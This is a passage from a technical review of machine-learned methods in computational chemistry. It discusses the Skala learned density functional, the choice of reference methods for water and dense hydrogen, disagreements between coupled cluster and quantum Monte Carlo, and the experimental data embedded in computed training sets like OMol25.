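| Breaking a molecule into separate atoms | 121,616 |
| Reaction paths and barriers | 114,640 |
| Weak attraction and repulsion between molecules | 62,501 |
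| Changing a molecule's shape | 59,507 |
| Adding or removing an electron or a proton | 49,095 |
| Artificial molecules and single atoms | 2,030 |
| Transition metals | 35 |

The first row matters most for general accuracy. Breaking a molecule into separate atoms leaves no bonds intact, so few errors cancel between the two sides of the reaction. Ehlert, Hermann and colleagues (2025) describe in *Accurate Chemistry Collection* how they produced 73,040 of these atomisation energies. They used a program to list every way of joining up to four atoms heavier than hydrogen, rather than starting from a catalogue of known compounds. The program used elements up to argon and limited only the number of bonds per atom. For five such atoms, they took a sample, partly with a small language model trained on a text notation for molecules. They then relaxed the structures with approximate methods. More than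 half of the resulting molecules contain no carbon, and many would look strange to an organic chemist.

The search missed diborane, whose bridging hydrogens don't fit the bonding rules, and cyclobutadiene. The team also deliberately removed every molecule in which triple excitations supplied more than 6% of the atomisation energy, because a large triples contribution can signal strong correlation, for which CCSD(T) is unreliable. This filter excluded even the ordinary fluorine molecule, F₂.

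For 137 small molecules, the method used to compute the labels differs from a more complete method by 0.51 kcal/mol on average, and the more complete method agrees with the best measurements to within 0.07 kcal/mol. Experiments are therefore part of the reason for trusting the computed labels.

Ehlert and colleagues don't report the total computing time for Skala's labels. It was almost certainly far below the 6.6 billion core-hours behind OMol25, since matching that would have taken an average of 16,000 core-hours per label. Most of the molecules are small because CCSD(T)'s computing time grows steeply with molecular size. Training took very little computing time by comparison. Microsoft reports about 36 hours on four graphics processors for an earlier version of the network.

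### Accuracy and speed

The usual test for a functional is GMTKN55, a collection of 55 sets of reaction energies, barriers and weak interactions in main-group chemistry. The table gives the weighted average error on GMTKN55, followed by errors for atomisation energies from a separate collection, all in kcal/mol. The last column gives the error in dipole moments, which measure how unevenly charge is spread over a molecule.

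| Functional | Type | GMTKN55 | Atomisation, 183 ordinary molecules | Atomisation, 17 strongly correlated molecules | Dipole error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r²SCAN | Semi-local | 7.25 | 3.84 | 11.67 | 8.95 |
| B97M-V | Semi-local | 5.56 | 2.52 | 6.95 | 11.54 |
| B3LYP | Hybrid | 6.38 | 3.73 | 5.25 | 7.09 |
| M06-2X | Hybrid | 4.83 | 2.39 | 9.70 | 7.73 |
| ωB97X-V | Hybrid | 3.96 | 2.14 | 7.39 | 5.18 |
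| ωB97M-V | Hybrid | 3.23 | 1.66 | 6.36 | 5.84 |
| Skala 1.1 | Learned | 2.80 | 0.92 | 4.61 | 4.43 |

Skala has the lowest error in every column, and on 32 of the 55 sets it was the best of the eight functionals compared. A recent hybrid functional that is partly a neural network reached a lower error on GMTKN55 (2.47), and DM21 reached 3.97, but both were trained on parts of the benchmark.

The Skala team removed most, but not all, of the overlap between training and test molecules. On a set of randomly assembled artificial molecules, Skala's error was 2.6 kcal/mol, compared with 14.5 for ωB97M-V. The training data include 1,960 examples of the same general kind, so this gap probably overstates how well Skala handles unfamiliar molecules.

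On a graphics processor, computing Eₓc with Skala took at most 30% longer than with r²SCAN. On ordinary processors, it took about twice as long for small molecules and nearly the same time for large ones. Hybrids took three to six times as long as Skala. These timings cover only the exchange-correlation step, including the extra exchange calculation in hybrids, so the differences for a complete DFT run will be smaller.

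The larger the molecules, the fewer uses Skala needs to save as much computation as its training labels took. A chemist who wants CCSD(T)-like energies for molecules the size of the training examples would need roughly 400,000 uses to reach that point. If the molecules are twice as large, each direct calculation takes 128 times as long, so about 3,200 uses are enough. But each use is still a DFT calculation, so Skala is far too slow for long molecular dynamics runs.

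### What version 1.1 changed and where it is weak

Microsoft Research announced Skala 1.1 in August 2026 in a blog post titled *Broadening access to Skala creates a faster path to predictive DFT*, some months after the paper describing it appeared. The first version was trained on about 150,000 labels, and the new one on more than 400,000. Version 1.1 also has a revised network and, for the first time, includes a little information about transition metals. Microsoft intends each version to replace the last, whereas hundreds of conventional functionals remain in use side by side.

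Thirty-five labels are few for the transition metals. Skala ranked in the middle on five metal benchmarks not used in training. On a sixth, the bond energies of metal-containing diatomic molecules, it had the largest error of the nine functionals compared, 9.3 kcal/mol, even though its training data included some of that set. The training data contains no elements heavier than xenon.

Skala also retains the fault that DM21's designers set out to fix. Its error was 12.7 kcal/mol on the GMTKN55 subset that tests how functionals spread a shared electron, compared with 8.7 for M06-2X. Skala has the lowest error in the table for strongly correlated molecules, but that error is still five times as large as its error for ordinary ones. The filter on triples kept strongly correlated molecules out of the labels that the team computed. Adding them would require a method that is reliable for strong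 correlation and fast enough to run many thousands of times, and the Skala team says this will take new scientific and computational advances.

### Good energies from bad densities

Fitting a functional to energies can make its densities worse. The error in a DFT energy is the sum of two errors, one from applying an imperfect functional to the right density and one from using the wrong density. If these have opposite signs, they offset each other, so a larger density error can improve the energy.

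In *Density functional theory is straying from the path toward the exact functional* (2017), Medvedev, Bushmarinov and colleagues computed the densities of 14 atoms and ions with 128 functionals and compared them with accurate coupled cluster densities. The functionals' densities had improved for decades, but according to Medvedev's summary, the trend reversed in the early 2000s, when designers turned to flexible formulas that were convenient to fit. Energies on standard benchmarks continued to improve after the reversal.

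Most of the criticism concerned the choice of test systems. Kepp (2017), in *Comment on "Density functional theory is straying from the path"*, pointed out that ten of the 14 systems had charges between +3 and +8. Such ions are extremely compact and play no part in ordinary chemistry. The energy errors came from quite different molecules, and nearly all of the nine offending functionals came from one research group in 2011 and 2012. Lehtola (2017), in *interesting article in Science on DFT*, a post to a chemists' mailing list, similarly complained that the result was mainly about a single family, the Minnesota functionals.

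Kepp also compared densities and energies for the same ions, using the energy needed to remove two electrons from each. The experimental value for B⁺ is 63.085 eV. B3LYP was off by 0.03 eV, while PBE0, which has no fitted constants, was off by nearly 0.3 eV. For most functionals, density and energy errors grew together. M06-2X, which had ranked low in the original study, did well on both.

These objections seriously weaken the claim that the whole field had gone astray. The mechanism is still a concern, and the table above shows signs of it in ordinary molecules. M06-2X gives better energies but worse dipoles than B3LYP, as does B97M-V compared with r²SCAN, and ωB97M-V compared with ωB97X-V.

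Sargsyan and Hsu call this an instance of Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops being useful once people optimise it, and see it as a reason to switch to neural networks, which can include physical constraints. But the law applies to neural networks too. A network with 385,217 parameters, trained only on energies, has far more freedom to cancel errors than any conventional functional. The Skala team knew this and tracked dipole moments during the second phase of training. After about 2,000 steps, once every calculation converged, the dipoles and energies improved together.

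That is good evidence against gross cancellation, though not conclusive. A dipole moment reduces an entire density to one number and a direction, so many different densities share the same one. For a single atom it is zero by symmetry, so it can't be used to test the densities of the systems that Medvedev and colleagues studied.

### How far built-in physics replaces data

Skala was trained on 409,424 numbers. OMol25 has 140.6 million labels, each with an energy and about 150 force components, or about 50,000 times as many numbers. The counts aren't strictly comparable, because Skala also receives a full electron density for every molecule. Even so, Skala learned from far less data, and in some ways it applies more widely.

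Solids are the clearest case, because the training data don't include them. In *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange–correlation functional in CP2K*, Pototschnig, Pöschel and colleagues (2026) ran version 1.1 unchanged on crystals. For 13 forms of ice, the calculated energy holding the crystal together was on average within 1.2 kJ/mol (0.3 kcal/mol) of the value from an accurate quantum Monte Carlo method. For 15 other materials, Skala predicted the band gap, the energy needed to lift an electron into a conducting state, with an average error of 0.43 eV. Widely used hybrids are about as accurate. A potential like UMA can't predict a band gap because it doesn't model electrons. Skala did less well on the spacing of atoms in crystals, which it consistently underestimated.

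Much of this reach comes from the known terms in the energy. Electrical attraction and repulsion act at every distance, with no cutoff at 6 Å. A new element changes the nuclear charge, which enters through an exact formula, and an added electron occupies an orbital in the calculation. A machine-learned potential has to learn all these effects from examples.

Skala still needed varied training examples despite the known physics built into it. When the team trained it without reaction paths, weak interactions or conformers, it was no better on average than a simple semi-local functional. When they trained it only on relaxed structures and reaction paths, it also predicted molecular shapes no better than a semi-local functional. Adding about 19,000 slightly distorted molecules to the training data made the predicted shapes as accurate as those from the best hybrids. The problem resembles the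 softening of potentials trained on crystals near equilibrium, and the remedy was the same.

Skala can learn a physical constraint from data. Electrons move faster as they avoid one another, so the part of Eₓc that accounts for this extra kinetic energy must be positive. A version of Skala trained only on atomisation energies mostly violated this constraint for single atoms, while the version trained on the full dataset satisfied it.

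The Skala team suggests that, at worst, the functional is as accurate as ordinary semi-local DFT. The evidence roughly supports this but doesn't guarantee it. On the metal pairs, Skala was less accurate than both r²SCAN and an older, simpler functional. The hardness proofs of Schuch and Verstraete also imply that no functional this fast could be right for every density.

Skala may prove most useful as a source of labels. The team proposes using it to label larger systems and then training potentials on the results, which would bring some of CCSD(T)'s accuracy to systems too large for CCSD(T) itself. Relabelling OMol25 this way would still require 140.6 million DFT calculations, though each would probably take less time than the original with ωB97M-V, a hybrid functional. The potentials would inherit Skala's errors, including those for transition metals.

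## Liquid water and dense hydrogen: choosing a reference method without a measurement

A surrogate reproduces the errors in its labels, and chemists usually find those errors by comparing calculations with experiments. Without experiments, they would have to judge the labels against other calculations. Liquid water shows how well that can work, because good measurements exist to check the result. Hydrogen at the pressures found inside giant planets is a harder case, since the measurements are indirect and the calculations still disagree.

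### Water from different density functionals

The choice of functional affects almost every property of simulated water. In *From Local Structure to Thermodynamics and Transport of Water*, Kretschmer, Altmann and colleagues (2026) trained seven potentials by the same procedure, each on a different DFT treatment of the liquid. Each molecule had 3.7 hydrogen bonds on average with the functional PBE and 2.9 with RPBE, and the PBE liquid was too much like ice. Neither functional accounts properly for dispersion, which is commonly corrected with an add-on formula called D3. Adding D3 to RPBE brought the density to within 3% of the measured value, but adding it to PBE made the water too dense. RPBE-D3 came closest to experiment overall, but no one could have identified it as the best choice from the seven sets of calculations alone.

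Computed melting points vary widely too. In *Assessment of First-Principles Methods in Modeling the Melting Properties of Water*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared potentials trained on four functionals with one trained on MB-pol, a water model built from coupled cluster calculations on small groups of molecules.

| Source of labels | Melting point of ice (K) | Density of the liquid at melting (g/cm³) |
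|---|---|---|
| revPBE-D3 | 313 | 0.924 |
| revPBE0-D3 | 303 | 0.895 |
| SCAN | 330 | 1.050 |
| SCAN0 | 322 | 1.039 |
| MB-pol | 262 | 1.019 |
| Experiment | 273 | 1.000 |

These simulations treat the nuclei as quantum particles because hydrogen nuclei are light enough for quantum effects to matter. In the MB-pol simulations, quantum motion added 385.20 meV per molecule to the free energy of ice and 384.44 meV to that of the liquid. The difference is 0.76 meV, less than a fiftieth of chemical accuracy, but its sign determines whether quantum motion raises or lowers the melting point. All four functionals gave the wrong sign, which implies that ordinary ice melts at a higher temperature than ice made with heavier hydrogen isotopes. In experiments, it melts at a lower temperature.

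### Errors from the network, the settings and the functional

A wrong density can come from the network, from the numerical settings of the DFT program or from the functional itself. Calculations can identify the first two causes without a measurement.

Li and colleagues compared four potentials meant to reproduce revPBE0-D3. With the nuclei treated classically, the potentials' melting points for ice ranged from 246 to 296 K. One of the earlier training sets contained no ice. When Li and colleagues trained the type of network used with that set on their own set, which included ice, its results closely matched those of their own potential. They also ran a short DFT simulation without a surrogate, which gave a density of 0.92 g/cm³ at 300 K. Another published potential gives 1.00 g/cm³. Li and colleagues suspect that its training set caused the difference, so its near-perfect agreement with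 the measured 0.997 may be accidental.

The numerical settings include the size of the basis set and, in many programs, a simplified potential that replaces each atom's inner electrons. O'Neill, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How reproducible are first-principles simulations of liquid water?*, found published densities for revPBE-D3 water ranging from 0.860 to 0.991 g/cm³. They then ran six DFT programs with much finer settings than usual and trained a potential on the results of each. All six densities were within about 0.017 g/cm³ of 0.930. This largely rules out the network and the settings, so most of the remaining 7% gap from experiment must come from the functional. The error also affects predictions about ice. In *Water Phase Diagram from a General-Purpose Atomic Cluster Expansion Potential* (2026), a potential based on the same functional put the melting lines of several forms of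 ice 20 to 30 K too high and missed one form, ice III, entirely.

Finer settings can also make agreement with experiment worse. Many groups adopted revPBE0-D3 because, with the usual settings, it reproduces the structure of water and how fast its molecules diffuse. In *More converged, less accurate?*, Beck and Marsalek (2026) repeated the calculations with a larger basis set and all electrons included. The density improved, but the liquid lost too much of its structure, and the diffusion coefficient rose by 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ m²/s, more than a third of the measured value of 2.41 × 10⁻⁹. Cancelling errors had produced part of the earlier agreement. A chemist without measurements would have had no reason to prefer the coarser settings, and so would have avoided this particular mistake.

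That chemist would still not know that the density of converged revPBE-D3 water is 7% too low. They would need a method more accurate than DFT to find that out by calculation.

### Coupled-cluster water from delta-learning

CCSD(T) is such a method, but it takes far too long to run at every step of a liquid simulation, and its forces are hard to compute. O'Neill, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Routine Condensed Phase Simulations with Delta-Learned Coupled Cluster Accuracy*, got around both problems with delta-learning, which splits the energy into two parts:

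E = E(DFT) + Δ

An ordinary potential, trained on about 1,000 DFT calculations of the liquid, predicts the DFT energy. A second, much smaller network learns Δ, the difference between the CCSD(T) and DFT energies, from isolated clusters of molecules cut out of the liquid. This difference is easier to learn than the whole energy. Its forces were about a hundred times smaller on average than those from the whole energy, and a cutoff of 4 Å was enough.

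The team enlarged the clusters until the density, structure and diffusion nearly stopped changing, which happened at a radius of 5.5 Å, or about 23 molecules. They also enlarged the basis set. Moving from the second of three standard sizes to the third lowered the density by 10%, so the second was too small, but extrapolating beyond the third made little difference. Starting from three different functionals gave consistent properties. These tests all compare calculations with one another, so none requires a measurement.

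The final potential gave a density of 0.989 g/cm³ at 298 K, against a measured 0.997, and a diffusion coefficient of 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ m²/s, against a measured 2.3 × 10⁻⁹. Its density peaked at 280 K, 3 K higher than in real water. The team didn't fit the potential to any of these measurements. The prediction wasn't blind, because the team knew the density of water and would presumably have looked harder for mistakes if the result had been wrong, but the convergence tests left little freedom to adjust the result.

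Labeling the full set of about 7,000 clusters took 1.6 million processor-hours, 87% of them for the largest clusters. The team found that 100 of those large clusters and about 5,400 smaller ones were enough. Using this smaller set with looser numerical thresholds cut the total to 15,000 processor-hours, about three weeks on a 32-core machine, without any loss of accuracy. An earlier CCSD(T) water potential, by Daru and colleagues, had taken 3.7 million processor-hours.

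### From many cheap labels to a few expensive ones

Transfer learning can work with even fewer computationally demanding labels. In *Machine learning potentials from transfer learning of periodic correlated electronic structure methods*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2022) first trained a network on 531 configurations with energies and forces from a fast method. They then continued training it on 200 CCSD(T) energies, each for a box of 16 water molecules.

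The finished network may keep some of the fast method's errors. To check for this, Chen and colleagues started with networks trained on three different fast methods, one that gives water far too much structure, one that gives it too little, and one that is about right. They retrained all three networks on the same 200 energies from auxiliary-field quantum Monte Carlo (AFQMC), an accurate method based on random sampling. The retrained networks produced nearly the same liquid, apart from a slight difference in how the O–H bonds vibrate.

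Delta-learning didn't work with so few labels. In a test with the same type of network and 200 energies, the simulation became unstable almost immediately. O'Neill and colleagues used thousands of clusters and a newer network design, so the two results don't conflict.

These methods reduce the computing needed for difficult systems. Two hundred labels, each as demanding as the benchmark calculation on FeMo-co, would take about 560 million core-hours, less than a tenth of what OMol25 used. But transfer learning relies on the fast method to get the general shape of the energy surface right. DFT misses some of FeMo-co's low-lying spin patterns, so a few hundred accurate labels might not be enough to correct it.

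Kim, You and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Cross-Domain Transfer for Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, applied the same idea to a universal potential called SevenNet-Omni. They trained it on 242 million structures from 15 databases, which between them use 13 different sets of DFT settings. Most of its parameters are shared, and a few belong to one set of DFT settings each:

E = f(structure; shared parameters, parameters for one kind of DFT)

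The crystal databases mostly use one functional and the molecular databases another, so a network trained on both can fit a difference between functionals as if it were a difference between crystals and molecules. Kim and colleagues discouraged this by penalising large values of the DFT-specific parameters, so that the shared parameters would capture as much of the chemistry as possible. They also recomputed about 0.1% of the structures in six of the other databases with the settings used for crystals, so that the training data would include molecules and surfaces labelled the same way as crystals.

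Only about 0.5% of SevenNet-Omni's training structures had labels from the more accurate functional r²SCAN. For the formation energies of crystals, its average error relative to this kind of functional was 0.047 eV per atom. A MACE potential trained on largely the same r²SCAN labels, without the other data, had an error of 0.084 eV per atom. The transfer failed for crystals made of molecules, because the r²SCAN data contained no molecules. For these crystals, SevenNet-Omni's r²SCAN predictions were off by 0.190 eV per molecule, while its PBE predictions were closer to the r²SCAN values, with an error of 0.103 eV per molecule.

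### Does liquid hydrogen change abruptly?

At moderate pressures, liquid hydrogen consists of H₂ molecules and doesn't conduct electricity. At pressures above roughly a million atmospheres (100 gigapascals), squeezing or heating it breaks the molecules apart and turns it into a metal. If the change is abrupt, the density jumps at a definite pressure, and the jump shrinks as the temperature rises until it vanishes at a critical point. Above that temperature, the liquid changes smoothly. Researchers disagree about whether the liquid ever changes abruptly or freezes before it gets cold enough to do so. The answer affects models of giant planets, where the boundary between the insulating and metallic layers may be sharp or gradual.

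For years, most simulations showed a jump. In *Evidence for supercritical behavior of high-pressure liquid hydrogen* (2019; published in *Nature* in 2020), Bingqing Cheng and colleagues used a machine-learned potential to run larger and longer simulations and found a smooth change. Valentin Karasiev and colleagues objected in *Elucidation of the subcritical character of the liquid–liquid transition in dense hydrogen* (2020). They ran large DFT simulations without a machine-learned potential and saw a sharp transition. Their densities for the atomic liquid agreed with the potential's apart from a constant offset, but they questioned whether one network could describe both the molecular and the atomic liquid correctly.

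Tenti, Jäckl and colleagues (2025), in *Hydrogen liquid-liquid transition from first principles and machine learning*, answered part of this objection. They trained a potential on PBE labels with an energy error six to seven times smaller than that of Cheng and colleagues' network, and the liquid still changed smoothly. They also showed how a direct simulation could produce a false jump. At 950 and 1,000 K, boxes of 128 or 256 atoms tended to crystallise on the molecular side, so the jump was between a solid and a liquid. The jump disappeared in larger boxes. A run of 10 picoseconds, typical of direct DFT, could also produce an artificial kink, and they estimate that reliable results near the transition take about 100 picoseconds.

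But early versions of the team's own surrogate formed molecular solids at around 1,200 K that shouldn't exist, even after they had added such structures to the training set. They fixed this by adding a penalty for errors in the average energy of the molecular phase. A small energy bias towards one phase can create or remove a transition.

Mathieu Istas and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *The liquid-liquid phase transition of hydrogen and its critical point* (2024), finding an abrupt transition that ends in a critical point. Both teams used potentials trained on PBE, so the choice of functional can't explain the disagreement. Both also studied how their results changed with the number of atoms, so the most likely causes are errors in the networks and differences in how the teams ran and analysed their simulations.

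### Hydrogen with quantum Monte Carlo labels

PBE may be the wrong functional for hydrogen. In 2023, Hongwei Niu and colleagues trained a potential on quantum Monte Carlo energies instead, and it predicted that molecular hydrogen stays solid at much higher temperatures than earlier theory and experiments had indicated. In *The phase diagram of fluid hydrogen near melting from machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Goswami, Niu and colleagues (2026) report that PBE melting temperatures are about half those from quantum Monte Carlo. They think PBE underestimates the dispersion forces that hold the molecular crystal together.

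Goswami and colleagues trained two networks of different designs on the same 13,800 quantum Monte Carlo labels, each for a box of 96 atoms. They tested for an abrupt transition by simulating larger boxes, with up to 2,592 atoms, and calculating how easily the liquid compresses. At an abrupt transition, the peak in compressibility grows in proportion to the number of atoms, N. At the critical point it grows as N^(2/3), and well above the critical temperature it doesn't grow at all. Both networks gave an abrupt transition, in which the density changed by less than 5%.

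With nuclei treated quantum mechanically, one network put the critical point, where the transition ends, at 2,031 K and 145 gigapascals, and the other put it at 2,470 K and 127 gigapascals. Their average energy errors were almost the same, at 4.8 and 5.3 meV per atom, so an ordinary error test does not reveal the gap of more than 400 K. Goswami and colleagues suspect that the networks differ in how they treat distances longer than any in the small training boxes, and are adding labels for larger systems to test this.

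The table lists how much each kind of error can matter for hydrogen.

| What changes | Effect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation: boxes larger than 256 atoms, at 950–1,000 K with PBE | The jump disappears | Tenti and colleagues |
| Simulation: quantum instead of classical nuclei | Transition pressure falls by roughly 20 gigapascals | Goswami and colleagues |
| Surrogate: a different network trained on the same labels | Transition pressure shifts by about 5%, critical temperature by about 18% | Goswami and colleagues |
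| Labels: the functional vdW-DF1 instead of PBE | Transition pressure shifts by about 70 gigapascals | Goswami and colleagues |
| Labels: quantum Monte Carlo instead of PBE | Melting temperatures roughly double | Goswami and colleagues |

The transition pressure depends most on the labels, but the critical point also depends strongly on the surrogate. On present evidence, an abrupt transition seems more likely than not, because the more accurate labels support it, as did earlier simulations that used quantum Monte Carlo directly.

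Experiments haven't settled whether the transition is abrupt. Researchers compress hydrogen with shock waves, or squeeze it between diamonds and heat it with a laser, and then watch for the sample to become shiny like a metal. This shows roughly where the liquid starts to conduct, but it can't distinguish a small jump from a rapid smooth change. Shock experiments also don't measure temperature directly. Goswami and colleagues suggest looking at the melting curve instead. If the transition is abrupt, the melting temperature should switch suddenly from rising to falling as pressure increases.

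### When CCSD(T) and diffusion Monte Carlo disagree

The hydrogen labels came partly from diffusion Monte Carlo (DMC). DMC starts from a trial wavefunction and uses random sampling to filter out higher-energy states. In principle it would reach the exact ground state, except that it keeps the trial wavefunction's nodes, the surfaces where Ψ changes sign. Chemists came to trust both DMC and CCSD(T) because they make quite different approximations yet agree well for small organic molecules.

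Al-Hamdani and colleagues reported in *Interactions between Large Molecules* (2020) that the two methods don't consistently agree on how strongly large, easily polarised molecules attract each other. The worst case is a C₆₀ molecule, or buckyball, inside a ring of carbon and hydrogen. *Systematic discrepancies between reference methods for non-covalent interactions within the S66 dataset* (2024) gives a difference of up to 7.5 kcal/mol for this 132-atom complex. At room temperature, an error of that size would change the predicted strength of binding by a factor of about 300,000.

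One explanation is the approximate treatment of triple jumps in CCSD(T). In *Understanding Discrepancies of Wavefunction Theories for Large Molecules* (2024), a modified treatment called CCSD(cT) brought coupled cluster close to DMC for all the large complexes tested. For the buckyball in its ring, the two methods differed by only 1.1 kcal/mol. This agreement is strong evidence against CCSD(T) only if DMC is right.

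*Intermolecular Interactions of Large Systems* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that errors in CCSD(T) explain most of its disagreement with DMC. It uses CCSDT(Q), which treats triple jumps fully and adds an estimate for quadruple ones. Nobody can run this method on such large complexes, so the study follows how the attraction changes as the molecules grow and extrapolates. For the complex with the largest disagreement, it estimates the error of CCSD(T) at no more than 4.5%, while CCSD(T) and DMC differ by 25%. For a pair of coronene molecules, which are flat sheets of carbon rings, the figures are 3.5% and 12%. The conclusion depends on the extrapolation being sound.

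Errors in DMC's nodes are one possible cause of the disagreement between CCSD(T) and DMC. *Nodal error behind discrepancies between coupled cluster and diffusion Monte Carlo* (2025) attributes the disagreement in hydrogen-bonded systems to these errors, though those systems are a different kind of complex. The approximations that make CCSD(T) feasible for a hundred atoms may also contribute. *Understanding Discrepancies of Wavefunction Theories for Large Molecules* notes that the stated error bars of one such approximation are sometimes too small, and that separate DMC calculations on the same complex can differ by more than their own error bars. The disagreement probably has several causes, and how much each contributes is still unknown.

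### How far internal checks can go

Convergence tests work well for choosing numerical settings. For water they worked better than comparison with experiment, which had favoured coarse settings because their errors happened to cancel. But convergence tests can't reveal the error from an approximation that stays the same at every setting, which is why six converged DFT programs could all give a density 7% below the real one.

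The variational bound can rank wavefunctions, with the variance as a further check. It doesn't apply to CCSD(T) or to DFT with an approximate functional, because both can give energies below the true one. DMC obeys the bound, apart from sampling noise and some technical approximations, so better nodes give a lower energy. However, the bound doesn't cover energy differences, such as the attraction between two molecules.

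A neural wavefunction accurate enough to settle the disagreement is also a long way off. The buckyball and its ring together have 672 electrons, 16 times as many as benzene. If computing time grew as steeply as Jiang and colleagues measured for short carbon chains, the complex would take more than two million times as long as benzene.

That leaves agreement between methods, which is more convincing the more independent the methods are. When the nuclei were treated quantum mechanically, Chen and colleagues' CCSD(T) and AFQMC potentials both closely matched the measured structure of water. Their agreement would have been good evidence even without the measurement, because the two methods treat electron correlation very differently. The two hydrogen networks' agreement on an abrupt transition is weaker evidence, because they share all their training labels. The nodes of the trial wavefunctions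 used for those labels came from PBE calculations, so if these nodes favour one phase over the other, both networks will have learned the same bias.

For the large complexes, the independent methods disagree, and the more exact calculations that might decide between them are feasible only for smaller molecules. Without measurements, a chemist could tell that the binding energy is uncertain by several kcal/mol, but not which method to use for labels. Two potentials, one trained on CCSD(T) and one on DMC, could both pass every test against their own labels and still differ by 7.5 kcal/mol.

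## Measured data inside computed training sets

DFT supplied every energy and force in OMol25, but its structures draw on decades of crystallography, drug screening and battery research. Measurements also influenced the functional used to label them.

### Proteins, drugs and DNA

The biological part of OMol25 starts from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimentally determined protein, DNA and RNA structures. Levine and colleagues searched it with BioLiP2, an index of molecules bound to proteins, and found 258,467 distinct pairs of a molecule and the pocket that holds it. They cut out each pocket, capped the cut ends and added hydrogen atoms. Experimental bond lengths are often too imprecise for DFT, so they simulated each pocket for about a nanosecond, with the protein backbone tethered, and ran DFT on the first and last frames. The atoms moved during the simulation, but the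 pocket kept its general shape and the molecule stayed inside it.

For more variety, they placed random drug-like molecules in 32,833 of the pockets. They chose pockets with a measured binding strength in BioLiP2, as a sign that a drug might act there. The molecules came from ChEMBL, a database of compounds tested for biological activity; ZINC20, a list of compounds for sale; and GEOM, a set of computed molecular shapes. They used only ZINC20 molecules within the limits on weight, flexibility and greasiness that drug designers use to pick starting points.

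| Biological source | DFT inputs | What experiments supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Molecules in their own pockets | 0.75 million | The pocket and its occupant |
| Random drug-like molecules placed in pockets | 4.65 million | The pocket and the lists of molecules |
| Protein interiors | 2.64 million | How the side chains pack together |
| Contacts between protein chains | 0.93 million | Which surfaces touch |
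| DNA and RNA | 1.47 million | Base pairing, stacking and unusual forms |

About 1.2 million of the inputs from protein interiors were not run through the simulation, so their heavier atoms are still essentially at the positions recorded in the Protein Data Bank.

### Metal complexes, electrolytes and force fields

A program called Architector built most of the metal complexes by attaching molecules, called ligands, to a metal atom. Most of the combinations are probably new, but Levine and colleagues picked 723 ligands from a summary of the Cambridge Structural Database, a collection of experimental crystal structures. They also allowed a metal to have a given number of neighbours only if more than 1% of its known complexes have that number. Promethium is radioactive and scarce, and the summary contains no complexes of it, so they allowed it the same numbers of neighbours as samarium, the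 next element in the periodic table.

They used real metal complexes from another experimental collection, the Crystallography Open Database, only for testing. The training set does include metal-free molecules from that database, such as boron hydride clusters and fullerenes.

For the electrolytes, the team took 223 mixtures from published work on batteries, ionic liquids and similar systems. They made 884 more by randomly combining ions and solvents from a list based on the same literature. The simulation temperatures also depend on measurements, because the team set them relative to each mixture's freezing and boiling points.

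A classical force field, usually OPLS4, then moved the molecules. The designers of the OPLS family fitted many of its parameters so that simulated organic liquids would have the measured densities and heats of vaporisation. The distances between molecules in the snapshots therefore partly reflect measured densities. Errors in the force field don't carry over into the labels, since DFT recomputed every energy. For some runs, Levine and colleagues mixed parameters from force fields that aren't fully compatible, because they wanted varied arrangements more than realistic motion.

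Some of OMol25 is less closely tied to experiment. The team generated about 149,000 small molecules by attaching 240 chemical groups to 77 cores, and they acknowledge that some may be impossible to make. But they took most of the cores from research on batteries and ionic liquids, and they filtered out molecules with several of the bonds typical of explosives.

### Crystals and adjusted energies

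Many entries in the Materials Project began as published experimental structures from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, and others are hypothetical variations on known crystals. Each experimental entry records that a compound exists, which can be very hard to establish by calculation. The proportions of different materials are also informative. MatPES, which started from Materials Project crystals, contains an extremely large number of structures with oxygen, which Kaplan and colleagues attribute to the many technologically relevant oxides in the Materials Project.

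Measurements also affect the Materials Project's energies directly. Some of its calculations correct for electrons staying close to one atom, and others don't. To reconcile the two, the project adjusts the energies to reproduce measured formation energies. It doesn't adjust the forces, so the energies and forces no longer describe quite the same potential energy surface. A potential trained on the adjusted energies is fitted partly to calorimetry data, although people would normally call its training set computed. MatPES leaves out the electron correction and so needs no adjustment, which means only its choice of crystals depends on experiments.

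### What the functionals were fitted to

In 1993 Axel Becke fitted the three parameters of B3LYP's parent functional to 116 data points from G1, a collection made up largely of measured atomisation and ionisation energies. The parameters set how much of each ingredient goes into the functional, and B3LYP uses the same values. Sargsyan and Hsu describe Becke's fit as supervised learning with a fixed formula and a small training set. Skala's energy labels come from coupled cluster calculations, but the first phase of its training used electron densities from B3LYP, so the G1 measurements had a slight indirect influence on it.

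The functional used to compute OMol25 went through a larger version of the same process. In *ωB97M-V*, Mardirossian and Head-Gordon (2016) started from a formula with up to 136 coefficients. They fitted about 10 billion candidate versions, each using only a few of the coefficients, to 870 reference energies. They then ranked the candidates by their errors on those energies and 2,965 others, and selected one with 12 fitted parameters.

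The 870 energies include 124 atomisation energies, 83 bond energies, 70 reaction barriers and 21 binding energies of small molecules with parts of proteins. Most come from accurate calculations, but 61 ionisation energies and electron affinities come from an older collection of measurements. Mardirossian and Head-Gordon set some of the weights by intuition, and gave ordinary weak interactions a factor of 100, compared with 1 for ordinary reaction energies.

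However, such a fit can carry very little information. Mardirossian and Head-Gordon required every coefficient to lie between −25 and 25 and listed the final values to three decimal places, so each coefficient can take about 50,000 values, or roughly 16 bits. Twelve coefficients, plus the choice of one candidate out of 10 billion, come to about 220 bits, less than 30 letters of ordinary text. Recording the positions of eleven atoms in a box 10 Å wide, to the nearest 0.1 Å, takes about the same number of bits. The estimate leaves out the design of the formula and a few constants from earlier functionals, but including them could not plausibly bring the total near the content of a protein database.

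Other designers avoid fitting to molecules and instead derive a functional from conditions that the exact one must satisfy, an approach associated with the physicist John Perdew. *Empirical Double-Hybrid Density Functional Theory* (2019) places ωB97M-V between this school and heavily fitted functionals, which have about three times as many parameters. Mardirossian and Head-Gordon explicitly enforced only one exact condition, that the functional give the right exchange energy for a uniform gas of electrons, which requires two of its coefficients, 0.85 and 0.15, to add up to 1. SCAN, the parent of r²SCAN, satisfies all 17 conditions known to apply to functionals of its type. Its designers settled what those conditions left open using atoms and model systems without chemical bonds.

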